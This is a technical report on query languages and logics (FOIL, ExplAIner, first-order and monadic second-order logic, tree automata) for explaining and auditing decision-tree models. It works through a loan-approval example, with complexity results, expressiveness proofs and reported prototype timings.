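A Boolean version of the loan tree needs four features, one for each test except the dead test n5. In order, they are "income ≤ 30", "debt ≤ 0.4", "debt ≤ 0.6" and "age ≤ 25". The approved applicant becomes (1, 1, 1, 0). There are 3⁴ = 81 partial inputs.

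The formula for a sufficient reason uses a helper formula, Full, which is true of complete inputs:

$$\text{Full}(x) = \forall y\,(x \subseteq y \rightarrow x = y)$$

$$\text{SR}(x,y) = \text{Full}(x) \wedge y \subseteq x \wedge \forall z\,\big[(y \subseteq z \wedge \text{Full}(z)) \rightarrow (\text{Pos}(x) \leftrightarrow \text{Pos}(z))\big]$$

Here x is the applicant, y is the proposed reason, and z runs through all complete inputs that agree with y. Suppose x is (1, 1, 1, 0) and y is (⊥, 1, 1, 0), which drops the income test. Then z can be (1, 1, 1, 0), which reaches L2, or (0, 1, 1, 0), which reaches L4. Both lead to approval, so y is a sufficient reason. If y also drops age, z can be (1, 1, 1, 1), which reaches L1 and leads to denial, so the formula is false.

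An abductive explanation is a sufficient reason that contains no smaller one. With z ⊂ y for "z ⊆ y and z differs from y", the formula is

$$\text{AXp}(x,y) = \text{SR}(x,y) \wedge \forall z\,\big(z \subset y \rightarrow \neg\text{SR}(x,z)\big).$$

FOIL can also express questions about the whole model. In an example by Arenas and colleagues, a bank asks whether its model could ever approve someone who is married and has no children. With seven features, of which the fifth is "has children" and the sixth is "is married", the query is

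$$\exists x\,\big(\text{Pos}(x) \wedge (\bot,\bot,\bot,\bot,0,1,\bot) \subseteq x\big).$$

Another query finds biased decisions, where someone with the same unprotected features would get the opposite result. It expresses the age comparison from the earlier fairness checks as a formula.

The variables in all these formulas stand for inputs to the tree, not its nodes, so two trees that compute the same function of the same features satisfy the same FOIL formulas. A user can express that income cannot change a certain decision, but not that the root tests income. Expressing what the root tests requires a logic over the tree's nodes, which the next section covers.

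### Two limits of FOIL

FOIL has no formula for "y is a smallest abductive explanation of x", even if the model is a decision tree. The 2023 and 2026 papers both prove this using trees with two blocks of features. Such a tree approves an input if every feature in at least one block is 1. The all-ones input therefore has exactly two abductive explanations, which are the two blocks. The second block is a smallest explanation if both blocks have nine features, but not if it has ten and the first has nine.

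A formula for "smallest" would have to distinguish these two cases. The proof uses a game in which one player picks partial inputs from one tree and the other answers with matching ones from the other tree. If the second player can always find a match for k rounds, no formula with k nested quantifiers can distinguish the trees. The second player can do this when both blocks have at least 3ᵏ features, so blocks of nine and ten are enough to rule out every formula with two nested quantifiers. Formulas with more nested quantifiers fail on larger blocks. The last step of the printed proof in *EXPLAINER* uses blocks of size 2ᵏ, which is smaller than its own lemma requires, but using larger blocks fixes the proof.

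FOIL's other limit is that some queries are hard to evaluate. The 2021 paper already contains one that is NP-hard for decision trees. An input is stable if changing any single feature leaves its class the same, and the query checks whether a partial input can be completed to one that is both positive and stable. In the Boolean loan tree, no approval is stable, because each can be turned into a denial by changing the answer to one of the debt tests. The denial of the 22-year-old with debt of 0.7 is stable.

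Later work showed that evaluating FOIL formulas can be even harder. The polynomial hierarchy extends NP to problems such as "is there a choice such that every reply to it passes a quick check?", and each further level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every". Arenas and colleagues prove that for every level of the hierarchy, some fixed FOIL formula is at least as hard to evaluate over decision trees as every problem in that level. Each formula belongs to some level, but unless the hierarchy collapses, no single level contains them all. Each call to a SAT solver answers only one "there is" question, so under the same assumption, even a polynomial number of calls isn't enough for some of these formulas.

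Evaluating a FOIL formula over decision trees takes polynomial time if the formula uses only "there is" or only "for every", but formulas with only "there is" can't express that an input is complete. In 2021, Arenas and colleagues therefore added predicates for complete inputs and for partial inputs whose completions all get the same class. Evaluating these richer formulas takes polynomial time for perceptrons, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, but evaluating some of them is NP-hard for decision trees.

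The other option is to restrict the models. Evaluating any fixed FOIL formula takes polynomial time on decision diagrams that test every feature in a fixed order and have a bounded number of nodes per feature. The section on tree automata describes a related result that explanation problems become tractable when certain parameters are small.

### Adding predicates and limiting quantifiers

A language that can express smallest explanations has to compare sizes. Both later papers add the predicate x ≼ y, which means that x defines at most as many features as y. With x ≺ y for "x defines fewer features than y", the missing formula becomes

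$$\text{mAXp}(x,y) = \text{SR}(x,y) \wedge \forall z\,\big(z \prec y \rightarrow \neg\text{SR}(x,z)\big).$$

This addition alone would make evaluation no easier, so both papers also limit how formulas may use quantifiers.

The 2023 paper starts with the language DT-FOIL, which allows any formula built from ⊆ and ≼, but questions about the model may quantify only over the tree's nodes or positive leaves. DT-FOIL represents each node by the partial input that records the answers on the path to it. In the loan tree, n3 corresponds to (1, 1, ⊥, ⊥) and L4 to (0, ⊥, 1, ⊥). The Boolean tree has only nine nodes, compared with 81 partial inputs, and the difference grows exponentially with the number of features.

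This restriction still allows a formula for "all completions of x are positive", because that is true exactly when every leaf compatible with x is positive, which is the same leaf-by-leaf check as before. The node predicate also makes DT-FOIL sensitive to the tree's structure in a limited way, although the variables still stand for partial inputs. For example, a formula can state that some node corresponds to a partial input that defines only income, which is true only if the root tests income.

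Every fixed DT-FOIL formula takes polynomial time to evaluate, so DT-FOIL cannot express smallest explanations unless P = NP. Q-DT-FOIL therefore allows one group of unrestricted quantifiers in front of a DT-FOIL formula, either all "there is" or all "for every". Users can join such formulas with "and", "or" and "not" but cannot alternate the two kinds of unrestricted quantifier. The formula for a smallest explanation fits this pattern because its only unrestricted quantifier is "for every z".

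ExplAIner, the language in *EXPLAINER*, works for more than trees. It replaces the node predicates with AllPos(x) and AllNeg(x), which are true if all completions of x are positive or all are negative. Its formulas have three layers:

| Layer | What a formula may contain | Cost of evaluating a fixed formula |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | any formula over ⊆ and ≼ | polynomial time |
| Quantified | atomic formulas, AllPos and AllNeg, then "there is" over all partial inputs and "for every" over those with a single defined feature | in NP |
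| Full language | combinations of quantified formulas with "and", "or" and "not" | a fixed number of NP questions |

The limited "for every" is easy to evaluate because n features give only 2n partial inputs with a single defined feature, and an evaluator can check them one by one. An unrestricted "for every" is possible only in the top layer, as the negation of a "there is".

These bounds hold for every type of model on which AllPos and AllNeg can be checked in polynomial time. Decision trees qualify, as do several kinds of logical circuits and formulas. Tree ensembles don't qualify unless P = NP. When no feature has a defined value, checking AllNeg on an ensemble means deciding whether its total is never positive, which Kantchelian and colleagues proved hard.

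Atomic formulas are harder to evaluate in practice than their polynomial bound suggests. One can evaluate such a formula by counting how many features show each pattern of values, regardless of which features they are. Two partial inputs, for example, show one of nine patterns of 0, 1 and ⊥ at each feature, and x ⊆ y is true if the count is zero for every pattern in which x has a value that y doesn't match. Any atomic formula becomes a statement about such counts that uses only addition and comparison. A classical method can remove its quantifiers in advance, after which evaluation is fast. But k partial inputs have 3ᵏ patterns, and the constant factor is so large that Arenas and colleagues consider the general method only of theoretical interest.

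Arenas and colleagues give ExplAIner formulas for every kind of explanation they discuss. The printed formula for a necessary feature appears to lack a negation. It is true if some sufficient reason omits the feature, which is the opposite of the definition.

### From checking an explanation to finding one

A fixed number of SAT calls means that the number depends on the query formula and not on the tree. To check whether a proposed explanation is a smallest one, a program first uses the leaves to check that it is a sufficient reason. It then makes one SAT call to search for a sufficient reason with fewer defined features. The proposal is a smallest explanation only if the solver proves that none exists. One call is enough whether the tree has ten leaves or 10,000, but the SAT formula grows with the tree, and solving it can take exponential time in the worst case.

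In many cases, however, the user has no proposal and wants the program to find an explanation. For some formulas in Q-DT-FOIL and ExplAIner, this is impossible with a polynomial number of SAT calls unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Both papers therefore define a smaller language for finding explanations, called OPT-DT-FOIL in 2023 and OPT-FOIL in 2026. A query has the form

$$\min\big[\varphi(x),\; \rho(y,z)\big],$$

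where φ describes acceptable explanations and ρ(y, z) means that y is preferable to z. With SR as φ, the order y ⊂ z gives an abductive explanation, and y ≺ z gives a smallest one. Other orders can ignore a feature such as gender or prefer inputs that differ from the applicant in fewer features.

To answer such a query, a program finds any x that satisfies φ, then repeatedly uses the solver to find a better one until none exists. Arenas and colleagues prove that the number of improvements is at most polynomial in the number of features. In the search for a smallest explanation, each improvement removes at least one defined feature, so an image with 784 pixels requires fewer than 800 solver calls.

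Users can also combine conditions, for example by writing a φ that requires x to be a sufficient reason for two applicants at once. In the Boolean loan tree, (⊥, 1, 1, 0) explains the approval of both the original applicant and someone with the same debt and age but an income of 40. Users can get a second explanation for the same applicant by having φ exclude every x that contains the first.

### Reported running times

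The reported times come from prototypes of FOIL and of the 2023 languages:

| Prototype | Models tested | Number of features | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOIL, 60 random queries | 24 trees with 100, 500 or 1,000 leaves | 10 to 350 | 0.213 s on average, at most 2.5 s |
| FOIL, 20 handwritten queries | trees with up to 400 leaves, trained on student performance data | mixed yes-or-no and numeric | under 1 s |
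| OPT-DT-FOIL | trees with up to thousands of nodes | up to hundreds | on the order of seconds |

The FOIL prototype ran on a personal computer with 2 gigabytes of memory. It handled only formulas with one kind of quantifier, so its running times don't show how long the hard queries take. The number of features affected the running times most.

The OPT-DT-FOIL prototype translates each query into a SAT formula. For AllPos, it gives each node a variable that is true if some completion of x can reach that node. The root is always reachable. From a reachable node, only the matching child is reachable if x defines the feature being tested, and otherwise both children are. The formula then requires every negative leaf to be unreachable. For ≼, the prototype counts defined features using extra variables, whose number grows with the square of the number of features.

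This prototype covers only part of the two languages, because its developers know of no efficient translation for arbitrary atomic formulas, but it handles every query in the paper. The timing tests used random data with random labels, which is useful for varying tree size but may not resemble real applications.

Arenas and colleagues also tried the queries on trees with 500 leaves that recognize handwritten digits from black-and-white images. Adding a single white pixel to one image of a 3 changed its classification, but flipping every pixel in an image of an 8 did not. Another query showed that the pixels near the center fully determine the output of the tree for the digit 1, so cropping the borders of the images would not affect it.

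### What Boolean features cost

Loan data contains numbers, so using these languages requires turning thresholds into yes-or-no features. The FOIL prototype by Arenas and colleagues does this by dividing each numeric feature's range into intervals, as in the earlier cell counts, but it splits at the query's thresholds as well as the tree's. If a tree tests age at 16 and 24 and a query mentions 18, four yes-or-no features can record which of the four intervals an age is in. The split at 18 is needed because the tree's age tests give the same results for a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old, but the query distinguishes them.

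Converting the tree naively can make it exponentially larger. The prototype avoids this by producing a decision diagram, in which branches can rejoin. The two later papers leave numeric features to future work.

Impossible combinations, which earlier made L5 seem reachable, also affect the explanations. In the Boolean loan tree, FOIL allows inputs with "yes" to "debt ≤ 0.4" and "no" to "debt ≤ 0.6". For the approved applicant, (⊥, 1, ⊥, 0) should be a sufficient reason, since it means that debt is at most 0.4 and age is above 25. It does not count as one in FOIL because the impossible completion (0, 1, 0, 0) reaches L6 and leads to denial.

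The path to L2, (1, 1, ⊥, 0), then becomes an abductive explanation, because removing any of its three values would allow a denial. The path is therefore minimal in the Boolean version, although it is redundant in the original tree. The reason that omits income, (⊥, 1, 1, 0), is also minimal and has three values, although two of them are about debt and one of those implies the other.

The Boolean version also makes explanation sizes misleading for the denied applicant. In the original tree, debt alone is a smallest explanation, and {income, age} is larger. In the Boolean version, the applicant is (1, 0, 0, 1) and has four abductive explanations, each with two values, so a query for a smallest explanation could return any of them.

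Excluding impossible inputs in the formula corrects this. Let c be the partial input (⊥, 1, 0, ⊥), which represents debt that is both at most 0.4 and above 0.6. Adding the condition ¬(c ⊆ z) to the formula for a sufficient reason makes it ignore completions that contain c, so it accepts (⊥, 1, ⊥, 0). However, a feature with k thresholds has k − 1 neighboring pairs to exclude, so the formula grows with the tree, while the complexity results above assume a fixed formula. Even after this correction, ≼ counts thresholds instead of the original features.

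If a lender needs only one abductive explanation, dropping one value at a time avoids these problems because it works directly with numeric leaf boxes. To find a smallest explanation, a program can give a solver the lists of features from the opposing leaves and have it find the smallest set of features that includes at least one from each list. This treats debt as a single feature however many debt thresholds the tree has, but it requires a separate program for this kind of explanation, which the query languages were meant to avoid.

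## What first-order and monadic second-order logic can say about a tree

To check whether a tree tests age only after testing debt, an auditor needs a logic whose variables stand for the tree's nodes, rather than its inputs as in FOIL. First-order logic (FO) quantifies over single nodes, and monadic second-order logic (MSO) also quantifies over sets of nodes.

### The loan tree as a logical structure

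Bojańczyk and Michalewski (2017), in *Some Connections Between Universal Algebra and Logics for Trees*, represent a tree by its nodes, their labels, and the relations "is the i-th child of" and "is a descendant of". In a decision tree, the first child is the "yes" branch and the second is the "no" branch. The loan tree has eleven nodes, n1 to n5 and L1 to L6, and formulas about it can use these predicates:

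- Income(x), Debt(x) and Age(x) are true if node x tests that feature.
- Approve(x) and Deny(x) are true if x is a leaf with that output.
- Yes(x, y) and No(x, y) are true if y is the "yes" or "no" child of x.
- x < y is true if x is an ancestor of y, meaning that x lies above y on the path from the root.

A label can also include the threshold, as in "debt ≤ 0.6", provided that the set of possible labels is finite. The rule that every age test lies below a debt test becomes

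$$\forall x\,\big(\text{Age}(x) \rightarrow \exists y\,(\text{Debt}(y) \wedge y < x)\big).$$

The only age test is n3, and the debt test n2 lies above it, so the formula is true. A program can evaluate it by trying at most 11² = 121 combinations of nodes for x and y. A formula with k quantifiers on a tree with N nodes requires at most Nᵏ combinations.

Two more formulas express the structural differences between the loan tree and its version without the dead test n5 and its leaf L5:

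| Property | Formula | Loan tree | Without n5 and L5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every age test lies below a debt test | as above | true | true |
| Some path tests income twice | ∃x ∃y (Income(x) ∧ Income(y) ∧ x < y) | true | false |
| Some approving leaf lies below "debt > 0.6" | ∃x ∃y ∃z (Debt₀.₆(x) ∧ No(x, y) ∧ y ≤ z ∧ Approve(z)) | true | false |

All three formulas rely on the ancestor relation. *On factorisation forests* describes FO with this relation as significantly more expressive over trees than FO with only the child relation. The truth of a formula that uses only the child relation depends on what lies within a fixed distance of each node. Suppose one tree has an age test far below a debt test, and another has the same two tests far apart on separate branches. If the distances are long enough, the surroundings of every node look the same in both trees, so the formula has the same truth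 value in both, even though only one tree obeys the rule.

### Counting deny leaves

No FO formula expresses "the number of deny leaves is even". The proof uses the same kind of two-player game that showed the limits of FOIL, but the players pick nodes from two trees instead of partial inputs. Potthoff's *First-Order Logic on Finite Trees* gives the rules for this version. Player II, who answers player I's choices, wins if the chosen nodes match in their labels and in their child and ancestor relations. As before, if player II can always win over n rounds, no formula with up to n nested quantifiers can distinguish the two trees.

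Two combs make a suitable pair of trees. Each comb is a chain of income tests with rising thresholds, such as 10, 11 and 12. Every "yes" leads to a deny leaf, every "no" leads to the next test, and the last "no" leads to an approve leaf. The labels record only that a node tests income. A comb with k tests has k deny leaves.

Combs with 16 and 17 tests are long enough for player II to win the three-round game. Player II copies short distances between chosen nodes exactly and answers a long distance with any other long one. "Long" means at least 16 steps at the start, then at least 8, 4 and 2 after the first, second and third rounds. If player I picks the fifth test from the top, player II does the same in the other comb. If player I picks a test far from both ends, player II can pick any test that is also far from both ends. At the end, player II has matched all distances of 0 and 1 exactly,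 so the child relations agree.

The same strategy works for n rounds with combs of $2^{n+1}$ and $2^{n+1}+1$ tests. Any proposed formula has a fixed number of nested quantifiers, so it is either true of both combs in some such pair or false of both, although only one of them has an even number of deny leaves.

MSO can express the property with a set X of all nodes that have an odd number of deny leaves at or below them. Bojańczyk and Michalewski use the same idea to count nodes. The formula states that such a set exists and leaves out the root:

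$$\begin{aligned}\exists X\,\big[\;&\forall x\,(\text{Leaf}(x) \rightarrow (x \in X \leftrightarrow \text{Deny}(x)))\\ \wedge\;&\forall x\,\forall y\,\forall z\,\big(\text{Yes}(x,y) \wedge \text{No}(x,z) \rightarrow (x \in X \leftrightarrow (y \in X \leftrightarrow z \notin X))\big)\\ \wedge\;&\forall x\,(\text{Root}(x) \rightarrow x \notin X)\,\big].\end{aligned}$$

The second line puts a test into X if exactly one of its children is in X. In the loan tree, the deny leaves L1, L3 and L6 are in X. The tests n3, n5 and n4 are also in X, but n2, which has two deny leaves below it, is not. The root n1 has exactly one child in X, so it is in X too. The formula is therefore false, as it should be for a tree with three deny leaves.

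### Boolean formulas

FO lacks more than the ability to count. Bojańczyk and Michalewski consider trees whose inner nodes are labelled "and" or "or" and whose leaves are labelled 0 or 1, and ask whether the formula each tree represents is true.

A decision tree raises the same problem if different parties control different features. Suppose an applicant can choose the answer to every income test but cannot influence debt or age. Income tests act as "or", debt and age tests act as "and", and an approve leaf counts as 1. The tree evaluates to 1 if the applicant can get approved whatever the other answers are.

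In the loan tree, n3 has the value 0 because one of its leaves denies, so n2 also has the value 0. Node n5 is an income test with an approving leaf, so it has the value 1, and so do n4 and the root. The applicant seems able to force an approval, but only through the dead leaf L5. Without n5 and L5, both n4 and the root have the value 0.

FO can evaluate such trees if there is a fixed limit on how many times any path switches between "and" and "or". For example, if no "and" lies below an "or", the tree is true exactly when, on every path down from the root, the first node that isn't an "and" has a 1 at or below it. Bojańczyk and Michalewski give a simpler formula, but it seems to require only a 1 below each "and", a condition that the false formula "0 and 1" would satisfy.

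Each further switch requires more quantifiers, and FO can't define the set of true formulas if the number of switches is unlimited. Chain logic, a restricted form of MSO whose set variables may contain only nodes from a single path, can't define it either. Full MSO can define it using a set T of the nodes that evaluate to true. A leaf belongs to T if its label is 1, an "and" node if both children belong to T, and an "or" node if at least one child does. The formula is true if the root belongs to T.

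This example and the deny leaves behave differently when a piece of a tree is repeated. The piece has a single gap into which another tree fits. If it contains one deny leaf, each repetition changes the parity of the number of deny leaves. In a Boolean formula, the piece either has a constant value or passes on the value from the gap, so using it twice in a row has the same effect as using it once.

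A property is aperiodic if, beyond some number of repetitions of a piece, one more never changes whether the property holds. For words, which are like trees without branches, FO can define exactly the aperiodic properties among those that MSO can define. Every FO property of trees is also aperiodic, but FO can't define every aperiodic property of trees. Bojańczyk (2020), in *Languages Recognised by Finite Semigroups*, gives the true Boolean formulas as a counterexample.

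### Leaves at even depth

FO can recognize binary trees in which every leaf lies at an even depth, even though it cannot tell whether a chain of nodes without branches has even length. Potthoff showed how to avoid counting on binary trees. His example concerns trees with at least one path of even length, but the argument also works for trees in which all paths have even length, which Bojańczyk sets as an exercise.

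A zigzag path from a node takes "yes", then "no", then "yes", and so on until it reaches a leaf. Its length is even when the last step is a "no" or when there are no steps. First-order logic can describe this path because the alternation involves only neighboring nodes, so a formula can determine the parity from the last step.

All leaf depths in a tree have the same parity exactly when, at every test, the zigzag paths from the two children agree in parity. If the depths are mixed, some lowest test has leaves of both even and odd depth below it. The leaves below one of its children then all have even depth and those below the other all have odd depth, so the two children's zigzag paths differ in parity. An FO formula can therefore express "all leaves lie at even depth" by requiring that the zigzag paths from the two children agree in parity at every test and that the zigzag path from the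 root has even length.

In the loan tree, the path from the root goes through n2 to L3 and has length 2. But the zigzag path from n3 to L1 has length 1, and the path from n3's sibling, L3, has length 0. The formula is false because L3 is at depth 2 and L1 is at depth 3.

MSO can express the property without this trick by using a set that contains the root and exactly those other nodes whose parents are not in the set. The property holds if this set contains every leaf.

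The zigzag requires distinguishing the two branches, which is always possible in a decision tree. *About the Expressive Power and Complexity of Order-Invariance with Two Variables* (Bednarczyk and Grange, 2023) builds on Potthoff's example to show that without this distinction, FO can't determine whether a complete binary tree has even depth.

### From nodes to inputs

This report derives the following connection between node logics and a model's behavior from the definitions in these papers on tree logics. The papers aren't about learned models, and the connection is not a published result.

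In a single tree, a variable for a leaf can stand for all the inputs in that leaf's box. The formula also has to exclude dead leaves. A leaf y is dead if its path takes the "no" branch of a test f ≤ b and the "yes" branch of a test f ≤ a on the same feature, with a ≤ b. If NoSide(u, y) and YesSide(u, y) state on which side of test u the leaf lies, then

$$\text{Dead}(y) = \bigvee_{f}\,\bigvee_{a \le b} \exists u\,\exists v\,\big([f \le b](u) \wedge \text{NoSide}(u,y) \wedge [f \le a](v) \wedge \text{YesSide}(v,y)\big).$$

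The large "or" signs run over all features and all pairs of thresholds. The loan tree needs three pairs for income, three for debt and one for age. L5 matches the income pair with a = 25 and b = 30.

The rule that nobody with debt above 0.6 gets a loan can then be written as an FO formula. A leaf breaks the rule if it approves, is not dead, and does not lie on the "yes" side of any debt test with a threshold of at most 0.6. The loan tree has no such leaf, which agrees with the solver's proof. The earlier formula about approving leaves below "debt > 0.6" gave a different result because it did not account for whether any applicant could reach the leaf. A property that compares two inputs, such as monotonicity, needs two leaf variables and more threshold comparisons, but it still does not need set variables.

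The formula for dead leaves lists the pairs one by one, so it works only if the auditor knows all possible thresholds in advance. An auditor can read the thresholds from a given model, but a formula for all trees with arbitrary thresholds would need infinitely many labels. Adding a relation that compares the thresholds of any two nodes would avoid the list, but the structure would then no longer be a tree with finitely many labels, and the results about such trees would not apply.

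A fixed list of tests also makes the difference between FO and MSO less important for single trees. If no path repeats a test, a tree built from five possible tests has a depth of at most five. There are finitely many such trees, so FO can define any property of them by listing the trees that have it. But with five tests and two possible outputs there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ trees, so the formula would be too long to use in practice. The combs in the comb example could be arbitrarily long because their labels left out the thresholds.

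### Ensembles and vote totals

One can join the trees of an ensemble under a common root. An input selects one leaf in each tree. If the number of trees has no limit, a fixed number of leaf variables can't represent this choice, but a single set variable X can. The formula requires X to contain exactly one leaf from each tree and no two leaves with contradictory tests. Checking pairs of leaves is enough, as in the clique method.

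No applicant can get a positive score from every tree in the three-tree loan ensemble. The set of leaves such an applicant reaches would have to contain the "no" leaf of A and the "yes" leaf of C, whose income conditions contradict each other. An applicant can get a negative score from every tree, for example with an income of 28 and debt of 0.7.

None of the chosen leaves lies above another, so X is an antichain. Bojańczyk and Michalewski point out that if no node has exactly one child, MSO is just as expressive when its set variables are restricted to antichains.

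With a fixed list of thresholds, the set variable mainly shortens the formula. FO can manage without it by listing every cell of the input space and stating, for each cell, which leaf an input reaches in each tree. With 20 features and ten thresholds per feature, there are 11²⁰ cells, or about 7 × 10²⁰. The version with a set variable needs only 55 threshold pairs per feature, or 1,100 in total.

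How the trees are joined also affects what the logic can express. If they all hang directly from one root and the logic has no order among siblings, even MSO can't express that their number is even, according to Bojańczyk. He adds a predicate for the remainder when a set's size is divided by a fixed number. Alternatively, a chain of extra binary nodes can join the trees one after another. This orders the trees, so MSO can count them the same way it counts deny leaves.

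Neither arrangement lets MSO compare vote totals for an unlimited number of trees. Bojańczyk and Michalewski state that every MSO property sorts trees into finitely many classes, and that members of the same class are interchangeable inside any larger tree. Consider partial ensembles made of single-leaf trees, in which "approve" leads by 0, 1, 2 or more votes. Adding three votes for "deny" produces a tie if the lead is 3 and an approval if the lead is 5. Those two partial ensembles are therefore not interchangeable, and the same argument applies to any two different leads. A property like "most trees vote to approve" would need infinitely many classes, so MSO can't express it.

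The comparison becomes possible if the number of trees is fixed. With 100 trees, the lead is between −100 and 100, so a formula can use one set variable for each of these 201 values. Boosted ensembles are harder because their trees contribute different scores, and the number of possible partial sums can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

### Deciding whether a property needs sets

An auditor who has written a property in MSO may want to know whether an FO formula would be enough. A program can check the property either way, because every MSO formula has an equivalent tree automaton, a finite-state machine that reads a tree. Wolfgang Thomas asked in the 1980s whether an algorithm can always decide if an MSO property of trees is definable in FO. For words, an algorithm can decide this by testing for aperiodicity.

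For finite trees with only the child relation, Benedikt and Segoufin found an algorithm that decides whether a regular tree language is first-order definable. Blumensath (2024), in *Some Remarks on First-Order Definable Tree Languages*, explains that their proof relies on each formula describing only a limited neighborhood. This no longer helps when formulas can also use the ancestor relation, because the root is an ancestor of every other node, so any two nodes are at most two steps apart.

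With the ancestor relation, the problem is open. Blumensath found one condition that every FO-definable property must meet and two others that each guarantee definability. An algorithm can test all three, but a property can meet only the first, and then the tests don't settle whether it is FO-definable. Potthoff had earlier found a pattern in tree automata, modeled on "and" and "or", that rules out an FO definition, though its absence doesn't guarantee one.

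Exact characterizations of FO also exist, but nobody knows how to turn them into an algorithm. Some build the definable properties by repeating an algebraic construction, and there is no known way to calculate how many repetitions a given property needs. Blumensath also lists a theorem by Thomas that a property is FO-definable exactly when it is aperiodic and definable in chain logic, but Potthoff reports a property that meets both conditions and has no FO definition, and presents it as a correction to Thomas. Even if the theorem were right, it would not provide an algorithm, because nobody knows how to decide definability in chain logic either.

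The problem is solved for some smaller parts of FO. *Tree Languages Defined in First-Order Logic with One Quantifier Alternation* (Bojańczyk and Segoufin, 2010) gives an algorithm for properties that can be written both with all "there is" quantifiers before the "for every" quantifiers and with the reverse order. *Deciding Definability in FO²(<_v,<_h) on Trees* (Place and Segoufin, 2015) does the same for properties that can be written with only two variables, in formulas that may use the descendant relation and the order of siblings. The rule about age and debt tests can be written this way.

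More recent work concerns infinite trees, which can represent all possible future runs of a system whose environment may react in several ways. *An Automaton-based Characterisation of First-Order Logic over Infinite Trees* (Benerecetti et al., 2025) describes two classes of automata that capture exactly what FO can express about such trees when a node's children are unordered. It also shows that FO can express that some run eventually reaches a goal or that every run stays safe, but not that every run eventually reaches a goal.

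Their extended version, *Automaton-Based Characterisations of First Order Logic over Infinite Trees* (Benerecetti, Della Monica and colleagues, 2026), describes Thomas's problem as open in every setting except finite trees with the child relation. For finite trees with the ancestor relation, they consider a characterization through deterministic automata the central challenge, since it would settle the question.

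## Tree automata as a checking procedure

A bottom-up tree automaton starts at the leaves of a labelled tree and gives each one a state that depends only on its label. It then works upward, giving each inner node a state that depends on the node's label and the states of its two children. The automaton accepts the tree if the root is in an accepting state and rejects it otherwise.

Let h(t) be the state at the root of a tree t. If the root has the label a, and its "yes" and "no" branches lead to the subtrees t₁ and t₂, then

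$$h(t) = \delta_a\big(h(t_1),\, h(t_2)\big),$$

where $\delta_a$ is a table with one entry for each pair of states. The list of states is the same for every tree, however large, so a state can record only a bounded amount about the nodes below it. Two subtrees in the same state are interchangeable inside any larger tree. The states are thus the finitely many classes that prevent MSO from comparing vote totals.

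### A run on the loan tree

The rule that every age test lies below a debt test needs two states. In state q1, the subtree contains an uncovered age test, meaning one with no debt test above it in that subtree. In state q0, it contains none. The tables are short:

- A leaf gives q0.
- An age test gives q1, because the test itself is uncovered.
- A debt test gives q0, because it covers everything below it.
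- An income test gives q1 if either child has q1, and otherwise q0.

The accepting state is q0. All six leaves of the loan tree start in q0, and the tests follow from the bottom up:

| Node | Test | "Yes" child | "No" child | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n3 | age | L1: q0 | L2: q0 | q1 |
| n2 | debt | n3: q1 | L3: q0 | q0 |
| n5 | income | L5: q0 | L6: q0 | q0 |
| n4 | debt | L4: q0 | n5: q0 | q0 |
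| n1 | income | n2: q0 | n4: q0 | q0 |

The root has q0, so the automaton accepts the tree. If the lender reorders the left side to put the age test first and the debt test below it, every applicant still gets the same decision. But the age test now gives q1, the income test above it passes q1 on, and the automaton rejects the tree.

### Translating between formulas and automata

*Tree Automata Techniques and Applications* (Comon, Dauchet et al., 2008) traces tree automata to work on circuit verification in the late 1950s and early 1960s. The central result from that period is Thatcher and Wright's theorem that tree automata and monadic second-order (MSO) formulas define exactly the same sets of trees. The theorem lets auditors write a rule as a formula and have a program turn it into a checking procedure.

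Translating an automaton into a formula is easier than the reverse. The formula has one set variable for each state, containing the nodes in that state. It requires each node to be in exactly one set, each node's state to match the table for its label, and the root's state to be accepting. The earlier formula for an even number of deny leaves works this way. Its set X contains the nodes in the state "odd", and all other nodes are in the state "even".

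In the other direction, a program builds the automaton from the inside of the formula outward:

- For "or", it runs two automata side by side, using pairs of states, and accepts if at least one of them accepts. This gives the union of the two sets of trees.
- For "not", it swaps accepting and non-accepting states, which gives the complement. This requires a deterministic automaton, one that allows only one state at each node.
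- For "there is a set X", it starts with an automaton for trees in which each node carries a mark showing whether it belongs to X. It then erases the marks, a step known as projection.

After projection, the automaton must allow either mark at every node, so it can reach several states at the same node. To make it deterministic again, the program builds a new automaton whose states are sets of old states. If the old automaton had $s$ states, the new one can have up to $2^s$.

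A variable for a single node works like a set variable with exactly one marked node, and "for every" is short for "not there is not". The rule about age tests therefore becomes

$$\neg\exists x\,\big[\text{Age}(x) \wedge \neg\exists y\,(\text{Debt}(y) \wedge y < x)\big].$$

The translation takes four steps:

1. The automaton for "y is a debt test above x" needs four states: no mark yet, only x so far, both marks in the right places, and an error state for everything else.
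2. Erasing the marks for y could produce 2⁴ = 16 sets of states, but only four can occur. They correspond to no x yet, x uncovered, x covered by a debt test, and an error.
3. The program negates this and requires x to be an age test. A covered x can no longer lead to acceptance, so the program merges that state with the error state, leaving three.
4. Erasing the marks for x could produce eight sets, but only two can occur. One includes "x uncovered" and the other doesn't.

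These two sets are q1 and q0, and the outer negation makes q0 the accepting state. The translation has produced the automaton from the loan example.

### What a check costs

Running a finished automaton takes one table lookup per node, so the time for a fixed formula grows linearly with the size of the tree. A tree with 1,000 nodes takes 1,000 lookups. Trying every possible value of a set variable instead becomes infeasible as the tree grows. For the formula about deny leaves, it would mean checking 2¹¹ = 2,048 sets of nodes in the loan tree and about 10³⁰¹ sets in a tree with 1,000 nodes.

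The method also works on trees too large for a computer's main memory. Koch's *Efficient Processing of Expressive Node-Selecting Queries on XML Data in Secondary Storage* uses tree automata to find all nodes that match a query in a large file of XML, a text format that stores data as a tree. The search takes two passes over the data, and the memory it needs does not in principle depend on the file's size. For a decision tree, such a query could list the age tests that break the rule instead of only rejecting the tree.

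Building the automaton takes the most computation. *Computations by fly-automata beyond monadic second-order logic* (Courcelle and Durand, 2018) describes the number of states as a tower of exponentials whose height is roughly the number of alternations between "there is" and "for every". Several "there is" quantifiers in a row add little to the height because the program can erase all their marks together. A switch to "for every" requires a negation, so the program must first make the automaton deterministic. Starting from four states, doing this once can give 16 states, twice can give 65,536, and three times can give a number with 19,729 digits.

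No translation can avoid this growth in general, because some short formulas have no small automaton. But many useful formulas, like the age rule, produce automata far smaller than the worst case. *MONA Implementation Secrets* (Klarlund, Møller and Schwartzbach, 2000) describes a tool that relies on this. MONA translates MSO formulas about strings and binary trees into automata, with set variables restricted to finite sets. When its developers began work in 1994, their first analysis of a program's pointers took four hours. By 2000, the same analysis took a couple of seconds.

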